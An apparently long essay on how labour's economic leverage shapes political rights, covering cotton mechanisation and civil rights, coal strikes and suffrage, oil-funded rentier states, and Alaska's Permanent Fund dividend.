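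Leaving was more effective for farm workers than bargaining. War factories and the army took so many of them that real pay for picking cotton more than doubled during the war. The South's rural Black population fell by 21 per cent between 1940 and 1950, according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*. Planters in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas responded partly by bringing in more than 300,000 temporary workers from Mexico between 1948 and 1964, as *'Somos Amantes Del Trabajo'* describes. They also began to buy machines.

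### A machine for the harvest

The mechanical picker drives along a row and spins wet, barbed spindles through the plants to pull the cotton from its husk, much as fingers do. In 1944 the Hopson plantation in Mississippi used early models to harvest a 28-acre field, the first commercial crop produced entirely by machine, according to TIME's *Cotton Milestone*. International Harvester began producing pickers commercially in 1948.

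*Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) compares the full cost of picking cotton by machine and by hand. The machine costs allow for cotton that the machine leaves behind or dirties, and the hand-picking costs include wages, transport and housing. Costs are in cents per pound of cleaned cotton, at 1960 prices. The last column gives the year machines first picked a tenth of the crop.

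| | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 | Tenth of crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 1951 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 1953 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 1960 |

Machines were cheaper than hand picking in the Delta states from the start, yet they took more than a decade to spread there, partly because hand labour was still the best way to thin and weed cotton until the late 1950s. A planter who got rid of his pickers in the autumn would have nobody to hoe in the spring. Chemical weedkillers then removed the need for hand weeding. Some planters also felt obliged to keep families they knew, and replaced them with machines only as they left.

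Machines harvested 6 per cent of American cotton in 1949, 78 per cent in 1964 and 96 per cent by 1969, according to Invention & Technology. Reliable counts of pickers do not exist, so economic historians use the amount of hand-picked cotton as a proxy. In the twelve states that Grove and Heinicke studied, that amount fell by about 9 per cent a year from 1949 to 1964, or roughly three-quarters in total. Hours of work probably fell even more, because heavier crops let people pick more cotton in an hour.

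### Pushed out or drawn away

Many planters insisted that they had used machines only to replace workers who had already left, but many workers remembered it differently. A tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, described how machines picked more of the crop each year until people were picking only the ends of the rows.

In an early version of *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, Peterson and Kislev (1981) agreed with the planters and attributed the whole net decline in hand-picking to higher wages in manufacturing. In the published version (1986), they attributed 79 per cent of the decline to higher wages outside farming and 21 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting.

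Grove and Heinicke nearly reversed this. They found that cheaper machines explained half or more of the decline, while higher wages elsewhere explained at most 26 per cent and, in most of their estimates, almost nothing. Falling cotton prices also contributed, as did the Soil Bank, a federal programme that paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton. In the four years it operated, hand-picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual.

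The figure of 79 per cent compares wages only with machines and leaves out other causes of the decline. When Grove and Heinicke set up their model in the same way, wages again had the larger effect, by about three to one. But wages explained only 26 per cent of the total decline and machines 10 per cent, so other causes accounted for most of it.

Their argument is weaker on pay. They point out that the real rate paid per 100 pounds of cotton fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, as one would expect if planters wanted fewer pickers, but not if pickers were becoming scarce. But Peterson and Kislev had already noted that hourly earnings could rise while this rate fell, because yields were rising quickly. Wages outside farming also tended to be high where yields were high, which makes the effect of wages hard to measure.

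The disagreement is partly about dates. Peterson and Kislev's published study begins in 1930 and so includes the war, when factory jobs drew workers off the land. Wright had earlier described the 1940s as a decade of pull and the 1950s as a decade of push, and this still seems the best short account. As workers left, labour became expensive, which made machines worth developing, and the machines then replaced many of the workers who had stayed.

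### Those who stayed and those who moved

Workers who lost harvest jobs did not necessarily leave the South. Heinicke estimates that the picker alone explains at most a quarter of migration in the 1950s. People with better prospects were more likely to go, and the old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the country. In 1946 Congress doubled spending on agricultural research, some of which helped planters mechanise, but displaced farm workers got almost no help with retraining or moving.

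In 1967 the federal minimum wage covered farm workers for the first time, at $1 an hour, which gave planters another reason to use weedkiller instead of hiring people to hoe. Senators who toured the Delta that spring found children without enough to eat. Some counties offered food stamps, but even the poorest families had to pay about $2 a month per person for them, and some families had no cash income.

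More than four million Black southerners moved north and west between 1940 and 1970. Many found much better pay in factories, but some of those factories were already closing or leaving. The historian Thomas Sugrue found in *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996) that Detroit lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963. Chicago lost 60 per cent of its manufacturing jobs between 1967 and 1987, according to the sociologist William Julius Wilson. Automation was only one cause, as companies also moved to the South, abroad, and to suburbs where Black families could not easily live.

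James Boggs, one of the signers of *The Triple Revolution*, had moved from Alabama to Detroit and worked for Chrysler. In *The American Revolution* (1963), he argued that when machines drove people off the farms, they could go to the cities and work on assembly lines, but people who lost those jobs to automation had nowhere to go. He called them outsiders. Many were young and had never worked in production, so they could not threaten to strike. Boggs did not want to stop automation. Like the other signers, he thought people had a right to a living without a job, and he expected the outsiders to fight for that right because unions were busy protecting their remaining members.

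The sociologist Sidney Willhelm was more pessimistic. In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), he argued that Black Americans were passing from exploitation to uselessness, as white employers found they could do without their labour. He compared them to Native Americans. White settlers had wanted Native Americans' land but not their work, and had killed them or confined them to reservations.

Willhelm's argument fits the hungry families of the Delta and, later, many Detroit neighbourhoods, but it fits southern industry less well. Textile mills that had hired almost only white people began to employ large numbers of Black workers in the 1960s, when federal law forbade discrimination and labour was scarce. The argument also does not easily explain why Black southerners gained so much political influence just as planters stopped needing their labour.

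### Courts, votes and boycotts

In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent in 1964 to about 60 per cent three years later. The increase came through federal law rather than concessions from planters who wanted to keep their workers. The Voting Rights Act of 1965, passed after years in which protesters had risked their lives, suspended literacy tests and allowed federal officials to register voters themselves.

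Migration also helped. Mississippi kept Black families from voting, but those who moved to Chicago could vote, and politicians competed for their support. John F. Kennedy won Illinois in 1960 by fewer than 9,000 votes, with strong support from Black voters in Chicago.

Black southerners could also boycott businesses. They made up about 75 per cent of bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, and from December 1955 they refused to ride for more than a year. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Freedom Song* stresses that domestic servants and day labourers made the boycott work. Some white women still wanted their housework done, so they drove their maids to work even though the mayor asked them to stop. The boycott was expensive for the bus company, but segregation on the buses ended only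 when the Supreme Court ruled against it.

A boycott pressures a business to give in when the boycott costs more than giving in would. *The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders, 2012) analyses local civil rights struggles by comparing these two costs. Suppose a shop takes $100,000 a month, a quarter of it from Black customers. A complete boycott costs it $25,000 a month in sales. If the shop desegregates alone and 40 per cent of its white customers go to a segregated rival, it loses $30,000, so it holds out. If every shop in town desegregates on the same day, white customers have no segregated rival to go to.

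In Austin, Texas, two national chains refused to desegregate their lunch counters unless locally owned stores joined them, and in Nashville six stores desegregated together. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) studied 334 southern cities after Black students began sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in February 1960. It found that a sit-in greatly increased the chance that a city's counters would desegregate, as did protests in nearby cities. Desegregation was also more likely where Black residents had economic leverage.

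Businesses in Birmingham, Alabama, lost millions of dollars in sales during five weeks of boycotts, sit-ins and marches in 1963, according to the historian Kevin A. Young. The property developer Sidney Smyer, who led the business community's retreat, said he was still a segregationist but "not a damn fool". The protesters wanted jobs as well as service. Pickets told shoppers not to buy from stores where they could not work as sales staff, and Wright (2013) reports in *Sharing the Prize* that the protesters kept up the pressure until every downtown department store had hired at least one Black clerk.

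A newly displaced sharecropper had little to spend, so he could contribute little to a boycott. Most of the spending withheld in boycotts was by people with other jobs. By 1950 only 31 per cent of Black workers in the South were in agriculture (Heinicke 2002, *Second Emancipation*). Black shoppers' leverage in Birmingham therefore depended on wages from steel mills, schools and white households. Reuther had likewise assumed, in his argument about cars, that buying power depended on wages.

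### Whether planters resisted less

Mechanisation may also have helped the civil rights movement by giving planters less reason to resist change. Alston and Ferrie argue that once planters no longer needed a loyal workforce, they had no reason to stop the federal government from helping the poor, and their allies in Congress let welfare laws pass. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, goes further and presents the picker as opening the way for the civil rights movement. If so, the planters' need for labour had been part of the workers' problem, which is hard to square with theories that elites grant the vote to people whose labour they depend on.

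The timing fits only in part. The historian J. Morgan Kousser notes in a review for the Independent Institute that Congress extended Social Security to farm workers in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before most southern planters had machines. He adds that southern politicians had other reasons to change, since cities were growing and nearly 40 per cent of Black adults in the South had registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act.

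Planters' economic interests also explain welfare votes better than civil rights votes. In 1964 congressional committees dominated by southerners let through the Food Stamp Act and the main law of President Johnson's War on Poverty. But only one of the 22 senators from the former Confederate states voted for the Civil Rights Act. Jerome (2020) found that the local planters and officials who planned mechanisation in the Delta wanted a modern economy that would keep Jim Crow, the South's system of racial segregation.

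Once planters no longer needed every available person at harvest, they could also evict experienced workers as punishment at less expense to themselves. In 1960 landowners in Fayette County, Tennessee, evicted Black tenants who had registered to vote, and some families spent the winter in tents. In 1962 a Mississippi planter evicted Fannie Lou Hamer, who had worked on his land for 18 years, because she had tried to register.

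The picker replaced workers in one industry while employers in much of the American economy were still hiring. People who left the fields could build cars in Detroit, vote in Michigan and send money home. When Birmingham police jailed hundreds of protesters in 1963, Reuther's union helped raise $160,000 for bail, which it could do because its members had jobs and paid dues. The history of cotton therefore cannot show whether displaced people could win or keep rights if machines had also taken over factory work and housework.

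## Coal strikes and oil states

A common view is that people gain a political voice because production, or the state, depends on them. This fits Europe's coal miners much better than it fits Black southerners. Miners could stop trains, factories and power stations by striking, and they struck most often in the decades when working men in much of Europe were winning the vote. At the other extreme, some governments are funded by oil and need little work or tax from their citizens.

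### Why coal gave workers power

In *Carbon democracy*, Timothy Mitchell (2009) starts his argument with how coal was transported. Before industrialisation, people got most of their energy from wood, crops, animals, wind and water, which were spread so widely across the countryside that no group of woodcutters could cut off the supply. By 1900 an industrial country took much of its energy from a few coalfields and moved it along a few railways and canals. Miners, railwaymen and dockers worked at the junctions of this network, and a strike at any junction could cut off the rest of the network.

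Miners were also hard to supervise. Traditionally, two men worked their own chamber underground and decided for themselves where to cut and how much coal to leave as a pillar to hold up the roof. Miners went on strike often, partly to defend this independence. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries. In Germany, a wave of coal strikes in 1889 persuaded Kaiser Wilhelm II to abandon Bismarck's hard line and support labour reforms. He called an international conference on working conditions, and on the day it opened in March 1890, about 260,000 miners in England and Wales went on strike.

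Mackenzie King, a labour adviser to the Rockefeller family and later prime minister of Canada, warned in 1918 that closing the mines and railways would paralyse a country more effectively than a wartime blockade. Mitchell argues that this danger helped push industrial owners and their political allies to accept the welfare state and universal suffrage, which would make workers less militant.

Oil production takes fewer workers than coal mining for the same amount of energy. Oil rises under its own pressure, so the workers stay above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen, and ships that burn oil need no stokers. Oil is also easy to ship overseas, and producers have exported 60 to 80 per cent of it since the 1920s, compared with about 15 per cent of coal. If a strike closes one oilfield, tankers can load at another. According to Mitchell, American officials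 justified spending Marshall Plan money on the switch from coal to oil in post-war Europe partly on the grounds that it would weaken the miners.

Oil workers did strike, and some found points in the supply network as vulnerable as any railway junction. In 1948 Iraqi workers shut down the K3 pumping station, which supplied fuel to the other stations on the pipeline. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. They then set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police caught them at Fallujah. In 1956 Saudi oil workers held a general strike and demanded a constitution and the right to form unions. The American-owned oil company identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them.

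These workers could stop the oil, but they were few enough to be surrounded or deported. More than a million men worked in British coal mines in 1913, too many for any government to treat that way. Yet British miners also lost their biggest dispute, in 1926. Other unions called a general strike in their support but gave up after nine days, and months later hunger forced the miners back to work on worse terms. Mitchell's account is therefore better at explaining how much damage a strike could do than whether a government would give in.

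Coal was not essential to winning the vote, either. France gave all men the vote in 1848, when most French people still lived in the countryside.

### The Belgian general strike of 1893

Belgium had large coalfields, dense railways and one of the narrowest electorates in industrial Europe. Only men who paid enough direct tax could vote, and they made up about 2 per cent of the population. The Belgian Workers' Party, founded in 1885, wanted one vote for every man. The party's leaders were wary of strikes, but the miners did not wait for their leaders. In May 1891 a strike that began in the coalfields spread to more than 100,000 workers, and Parliament agreed to consider changing the constitution.

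On 11 April 1893 Parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the party called a general strike. Three days later, 15,000 miners were on strike near Mons and 65 factories had stopped in Verviers, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The Press Association cable *Labour Riots* put the number of strikers at 50,000, but historians have since estimated about 200,000. Miners built barricades and cut telegraph lines, and a group of workers beat the mayor of Brussels. Soldiers, police and civil guards killed 13 to 20 people.

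On 17 April the socialist leaders offered to end the strike if Parliament abolished the tax qualification. The next day the Chamber accepted a compromise by 119 votes to 14. Every man aged 25 or over got one vote. Heads of families aged at least 35 who paid a small household tax could have one extra vote, as could men with property or savings. Educated men could have two extra votes. Nobody could have more than three votes.

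The electorate grew about tenfold, to 21 per cent of the population, according to the Belgian Senate's *Suffrage universel pur et simple*. But in 1894, 38 per cent of voters had two or three votes each, and together they cast 60 per cent of the total. The socialists entered Parliament for the first time with 28 of the 152 seats, and the Catholic party kept a large majority.

Accounts differ on why Parliament gave way after only six days. The Spectator's *News of the Week* for 22 April reported that many workers had ignored the call to strike, and complained that the Chamber "gave way before violence". The Global Nonviolent Action Database credits the stoppages and mass demonstrations. Six days without work could hardly have ruined Belgian industry, so members of Parliament probably feared what might come next more than the losses so far. The strike mattered partly because it put angry crowds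 on the streets of every industrial town at once.

Later strikes support this reading. Julius Braunthal's chapter *The Debate in the International on the General Strike* describes how the Belgian government prepared for the next strike, in 1902, by calling up reservists to reinforce its 60,000 troops. Parliament again rejected equal votes, and the civil guard killed six demonstrators in Louvain. The party decided that continuing would mean civil war and told the strikers to return to work.

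| Strike | What happened | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1842 | Hundreds of thousands struck until hunger forced them back after three weeks | None |
| Belgium, 1893 | Strikes and riots for six days | A vote for every man, and extra votes for some |
| Belgium, 1902 | Government ready with troops | None |
| Sweden, 1902 | Industry and transport stopped for three days, as planned | None for seven years |
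| Belgium, 1913 | 350,000 struck, mostly peacefully | A promise to review plural voting |

Belgian industry needed its miners as much in 1902 as in 1893, and the Swedish strikers stopped nearly everything they meant to stop. Workers who were needed could cause disruption, but governments could withstand it for a few days or weeks, usually longer than families could go without wages. A strike could also provoke a government into taking rights away. In 1903 Dutch railwaymen refused to do the work of striking dockers and won. The government responded with a law against strikes by railway workers and public employees, and a general strike failed to stop the law.

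### Why an elite would give away the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson concluded in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that a frightened elite would share power, rather than just offer money, because workers would not believe the offer. Workers are dangerous only occasionally, for example during a depression or after a lost war, and once the danger passes the elite has no reason to keep paying. The vote is more reliable because it lets workers set taxes themselves even when they pose no threat.

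Suppose that the most the elite can pay workers in a year is $T$, and that a revolt is possible in a fraction $q$ of future years. Workers value each year at a fraction $\beta$ of the year before it. If the elite pays only when it has to, its offer during a crisis is worth:

$$T\left(1 + \frac{\beta q}{1-\beta}\right)$$

Let $T$ be 40 and $\beta$ be 0.9, and suppose a revolution would be worth 300 to the workers after its costs. If revolts are possible in one year out of ten, the elite's offer is worth only 76, so the workers revolt. With the vote, they could take 40 every year, which would be worth 400, and they would have no reason to revolt. The elite would lose 40 a year but keep everything else it owned.

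The result reverses if workers can nearly always threaten revolt. When revolts are possible in eight years out of ten, the elite has to keep paying, so its offer is worth 328 and it can keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why German workers, who were unusually well organised, got sickness insurance and pensions decades before they got a government answerable to Parliament. By this reasoning, employers' steady need for labour could bring workers better pay without political power. Workers have most reason to insist on the vote when they are strong but expect to become weaker.

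An elite can also use force. In a version of the model from *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014), the elite prefers repression to democracy if repression costs less than everything it expects to lose by sharing power. In the example, that loss is 40 a year for ever, which has a present value of 400. The Belgian government's preparations before the 1902 strike lowered the cost of repression.

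### Testing the threat of revolution

The theory is hard to test because a bad harvest or a depression might cause both riots and reform. Aidt and Jensen therefore measured the threat of revolution by counting revolutionary events in other European countries between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that news of these events would alarm rulers and encourage rebels elsewhere. In March 1848, for example, people died in fighting in Vienna and Berlin, and the Danish king offered the crowds outside his palace a liberal constitution two days after the fighting in Berlin.

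Each additional revolutionary event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and a 75 per cent increase in the odds of a major reform there. If a country had a 4 per cent chance of reform in a given year, a revolution next door would raise it to almost 7 per cent.

Aidt and Jensen present good evidence that fear of revolution helped to extend the vote. They controlled for income, education, the growth of cities, inequality, trade and war, as well as lasting differences between countries. An unmeasured factor could still explain the result, but it would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as everything they measured.

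The statistical evidence on strikes is much weaker. An earlier study linked strikes to voting reforms in 12 western European countries between 1880 and the Second World War, but Aidt and Jensen report that the link does not hold up after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for events that affected all of them at once. Industry's need for workers may still have mattered, since factories and mines brought together the people rulers feared. But people without jobs can also have the numbers and organisation that a revolt needs.

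The economist Roger Congleton objects that parliaments passed these reforms under their existing rules, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report his objection in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, alongside further evidence for the theory. The first point does little to weaken the theory, because a ruler who acts early to prevent a revolution would normally use ordinary legislation. The failed demonstrations are a bigger problem, because if historians call a threat credible only when it worked, the theory can explain any outcome. Counting revolutions in other countries avoids this problem, because nobody has to judge how frightening a local crowd was.

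Aidt and colleagues also studied the Swing Riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. Places close to the riots became more likely to elect supporters of reform. Aidt and colleagues estimate that, without the riots, the two parties that favoured reform would not have won the majority that passed the Great Reform Act of 1832. Workers whom machines were replacing thus helped to change the constitution, but the Act gave the vote to middle-class men and nothing to the labourers.

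### Sewers, soldiers and votes for women

An elite may also extend the vote because it expects to gain. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that when few people can vote, politicians offer those voters favours and neglect public services.

A hypothetical town has 1,000 voters and £10,000 to spend. A sewer would cost all the money and be worth £15 to each voter. A candidate can beat a rival who promises the sewer by offering nearly £20 each to 501 voters. But the average voter then gets only £10, because almost half of them get nothing. If the town extends the vote to 20,000 people, the same money would give a majority only about £1 each, so both candidates promise the sewer. The original voters gain £5 on average by giving up their exclusive right to vote.

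Small electorates encouraged favours. The Belgian Senate describes how candidates under the old tax qualification paid for voters' travel, gave them banquets and handed out five-franc coins. In 1884 a candidate in Virton won by 300 votes to 293. Bribery continued after the electorate grew. In 1912 a landlady in Ostend offered her tenants two francs and a month's free rent to vote Catholic.

Lizzeri and Persico applied their theory to Victorian Britain, where crowded towns badly needed drains and clean water. The theory fits Belgium less well, because politicians elected under the old franchise refused to extend the vote until workers filled the streets.

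The state can also need people as soldiers. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that inequality tends to shrink when governments need a large share of the population to fight. Swedish campaigners linked military service to voting rights with the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and to many women over 30. In Belgium, three general strikes had not won men an equal vote. Soon after the war, the country's Catholics, Liberals and socialists agreed that plural voting was no longer defensible, and men got the equal vote in May 1919.

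Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform. But revolutions broke out in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918, so it is hard to tell how much politicians were rewarding soldiers and how much they feared them. States have also relied on soldiers without giving them an equal vote. Prussia conscripted its men for about a century while giving the rich far more weight in its elections.

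Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?*, using worldwide data, found that poorer men got the vote in response to revolutionary threats, but women generally got it because parties already competing for power hoped to benefit from their votes. A group can therefore gain rights without threatening revolution if competing parties expect to need its support.

### How oil can free a government from its citizens

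A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. He observed that a government with large oil revenues could expand without taxing its citizens, which left it freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

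Suppose two governments each spend 100 a year. One raises 90 by taxing its citizens' work and spending, and the other raises 10 this way and the rest from oil. If half the citizens stop working, the first government loses 45 and the second loses 5. The oil government can also use its income to give people jobs and cheap fuel, and to pay soldiers and police to deal with anyone still dissatisfied. Some writers expect income from AI to have a similar effect.

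Some direct evidence about taxes comes from an experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, which Ross (2013) describes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. A treatment involving taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while one involving windfall income did not. Surveys in 15 African countries suggest that people demand less democracy when resource income rises and they think the government is less strict about collecting taxes.

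A government funded by oil still depends on the workers who produce the oil, even when they are few. In the autumn of 1978, a strike by about 37,000 Iranian oil workers cut production from around 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped bring down the Shah. The workers did not gain lasting political influence, because the Islamic Republic soon suppressed independent workers' councils.

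### The dispute over the resource curse

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) was the first well-known statistical test of these ideas. It compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those whose economies depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for other differences.

He later pointed out a weakness in his measure, which divided a country's fuel exports by its GDP. A poor country burns little of its own oil and exports the rest, so it can look more dependent on oil than a rich country that produces more per person. The United States, for example, produces more oil per person than Nigeria, but Nigeria exports more. Later studies therefore used the value of oil production per person, and most still found that oil was associated with less democracy. One review combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and reached the same conclusion.

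Comparing countries can still mislead. Saudi Arabia has more oil than Denmark and less democracy, but it was already an absolute monarchy when drillers found the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead used records going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself before and after its oil income changed. The link between oil and dictatorship then disappeared, and in some tests more oil went with more democracy.

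Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo had combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised it and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data but let the effect of oil differ after 1980, and found that oil made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies in the later period.

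This is a good reply, because a government can't buy support with money that a foreign company has taken. But it limits the evidence to a few decades and a small number of oil-rich countries, many of them neighbours. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The small Gulf states may exist as separate countries partly because oil gave Britain a reason to protect them, while larger neighbours absorbed similar territories. If so, treating each state as an independent test exaggerates the link between oil and monarchy. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner found no evidence of a curse. They also note that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite being major oil producers.

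Ross concludes that oil helps existing dictatorships survive, which is a narrower claim than saying that oil destroys democracy. No country with a very high oil income per person became a lasting democracy between 1960 and 2006. Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms democracy in poorer countries.

### Norway, Qatar and Kuwait

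Norway found a major oilfield in the North Sea in 1969. By then its Parliament had controlled the government for 85 years. All men had been able to vote since 1898 and all women since 1913. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, explains why this order matters. A ruler accepts limits on his power when he needs the support of people who can afford to withdraw it. Oil income reduces that need, so a ruler without such limits has little reason to accept them. If the limits are already firmly in place, they also apply to the oil money.

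Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and saves the state's oil income in a fund worth about $2 trillion. Under a rule that Parliament adopted in 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return, now about 3 per cent a year. It spends the money on public services, whereas Alaska pays residents a dividend.

Norway's oil fund covers roughly a quarter of government spending, and taxes on people's work and purchases cover most of the rest. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can control a huge oil income, but much weaker evidence that a democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' work, because the Norwegian state still needs it.

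The Al Thani family already ruled Qatar when it became independent in 1971, the year Norway began producing oil. The government does not tax wages, provides free schooling and health care, and employs most citizens who work. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do nearly all the private sector's work and risk deportation if they strike. The government therefore does not need its citizens' taxes or most of their labour.

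In September 2011, during the Arab uprisings, Qatar raised the pay of civilian state employees by 60 per cent and that of military officers by up to 120 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows why an elite might prefer pay rises like these to sharing power. A government's promise to keep paying is also more believable when it has a large, steady income from gas.

Qatar held its first national legislative election in 2021, for 30 of the 45 seats on an advisory council. In 2024, about 90 per cent of voters approved a constitutional change that ended these elections. The referendum is poor evidence of what citizens wanted, because the ruling family bans political parties, though many citizens may have been satisfied with the arrangement.

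Kuwait shows more clearly how a group can lose its influence. Before oil, its rulers depended on pearl merchants for customs duties and loans. In 1910 several of the richest merchants left in protest at new taxes, and the ruler gave in to get them back. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how oil income later freed the rulers from relying on the merchants, who in effect gave up their say in government for a share of the wealth. The merchants stayed rich, but they could no longer win concessions by threatening to leave.

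Political life continued in Kuwait despite its oil wealth. From 1963 the country had an elected parliament that could question ministers and force them out, though the emir suspended it several times, most recently in 2024 for up to four years.

There is better evidence that oil makes political rights harder to win than that it makes established rights harder to keep. Few countries were secure democracies before they became rich in oil. Those that were, such as Norway, still tax their citizens, so they provide no evidence of what happens when an old democracy no longer needs most of its people's work or taxes.

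Venezuela is a reason not to rely too much on Norway's example. Oil income helped keep democracy stable there after 1958, because the parties could share it instead of fighting over taxes. When Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, Venezuela had held competitive elections for forty years, about twice as long as West Germany had when Norway found its oil. Managers and workers at the state oil company struck for two months from December 2002 to force him out, and he dismissed about 18,000 of them. As oil prices rose, he used the income to pay for popular social programmes while he took control of the courts and closed or intimidated much of the opposition media.

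## Alaska's dividend and other incomes without work

Like Norway, Alaska invests part of its oil income, but it pays some of the returns directly to residents. Since 1982, almost everyone who has lived in the state for at least a year, including children, has received a yearly payment called the Permanent Fund dividend, which is the same amount for each person in a given year. The dividend has never been large enough to live on, but it is the longest-running example of purchasing power that does not depend on having a job.

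### How the fund works

North Slope oil brought Alaska large sums in the 1970s, and legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and some related income into a permanent fund. The first deposit was $734,000. By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

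About $74 billion of this is principal, which the state may invest but cannot spend without amending the constitution again. Investment income goes into a separate earnings reserve, which held about $18 billion. A simple majority of the legislature can spend the reserve. The governor appoints six trustees to oversee the corporation that invests the money.

The fund now depends very little on new oil. In the year to June 2026 it received $535 million in mineral royalties, while its investments earned $10.1 billion. A law passed in 2018 limits the state's annual withdrawals to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, or about $4 billion for the current budget. The corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) puts the fund's share of state revenue at about two-thirds. Alaskans pay no state income or sales tax, so their government depends much less on their earnings than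 Norway's does on Norwegians' earnings.

The legislature first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. In 1982 everyone eligible got $1,000 instead. Under the formula still in state law, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 per cent of the total and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $25 billion over five years, about $2.6 billion would go to dividends, or $4,200 each for 625,000 people.

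The dividend was as low as $331 in 1984 and reached $2,072 in 2015, the last year the state followed the formula. In 2026 it was $1,000, plus $200 of "energy relief" that the state could afford because war with Iran had raised oil prices. The $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation (Sabbatini 2026, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*).

A family of three therefore received $3,600 in 2026. The average American household spends about $78,000 a year, so the payment would cover two to three weeks of spending. It matters much more to families with little money and high heating costs. Fortune (2025) described a mother with a $2,600 fuel bill, which three $1,000 dividends covered.

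### Effects on work and poverty

The dividend's effect on work is hard to measure because everyone in Alaska gets it, leaving nobody in the state as a comparison. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) used a synthetic control, a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota that closely resembled Alaska between 1977 and 1981. In both the real Alaska and the synthetic one, 63.9 per cent of people aged 16 or over had jobs.

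From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate differed from the comparison rate by an average of a tenth of a percentage point. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times for states and years with no new dividend. In 94 per cent of these cases the gap was larger than Alaska's, so there is no sign that the dividend changed the number of people in work.

The dividend did seem to change how much Alaskans worked. The share with part-time jobs was 1.8 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state, an increase of 17 per cent. Married women accounted for much of the change. Some may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job when they would otherwise not have worked.

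Using studies of lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu calculated that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. They also estimated that dividend spending in local shops and restaurants should have raised it by 1.0 point, which would offset part of the fall. The evidence for this second effect is only suggestive. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state, as one would expect if local spending created jobs.

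The study's margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 points in employment to a rise of 3.3, so it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, and oil was transforming its economy, so even a carefully weighted mixture of Utah and Wyoming may not show what would have happened without the dividend. The results are good evidence that a few thousand dollars per family does not make people stop working in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a payment big enough to replace a wage.

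The evidence on poverty is stronger. Official statistics missed much of the dividend income paid to children, so in *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024), the economist Matthew Berman corrected the census records and calculated poverty with and without the payments. He estimated that the dividend had reduced the number of poor Alaskans by 20 to 40 per cent since 1990. Among Indigenous people in rural areas, where jobs are scarce, it lowered the poverty rate from 28 per cent to less than 22. The effect has weakened since 2000 because inflation has eroded the dividend's value. The method assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which is fairly reasonable given the employment results.

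### The cut of 2016

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, and the state no longer had enough money for both its usual services and a full dividend. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends under the formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, so Alaskans received $1,022 each. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority but did not.

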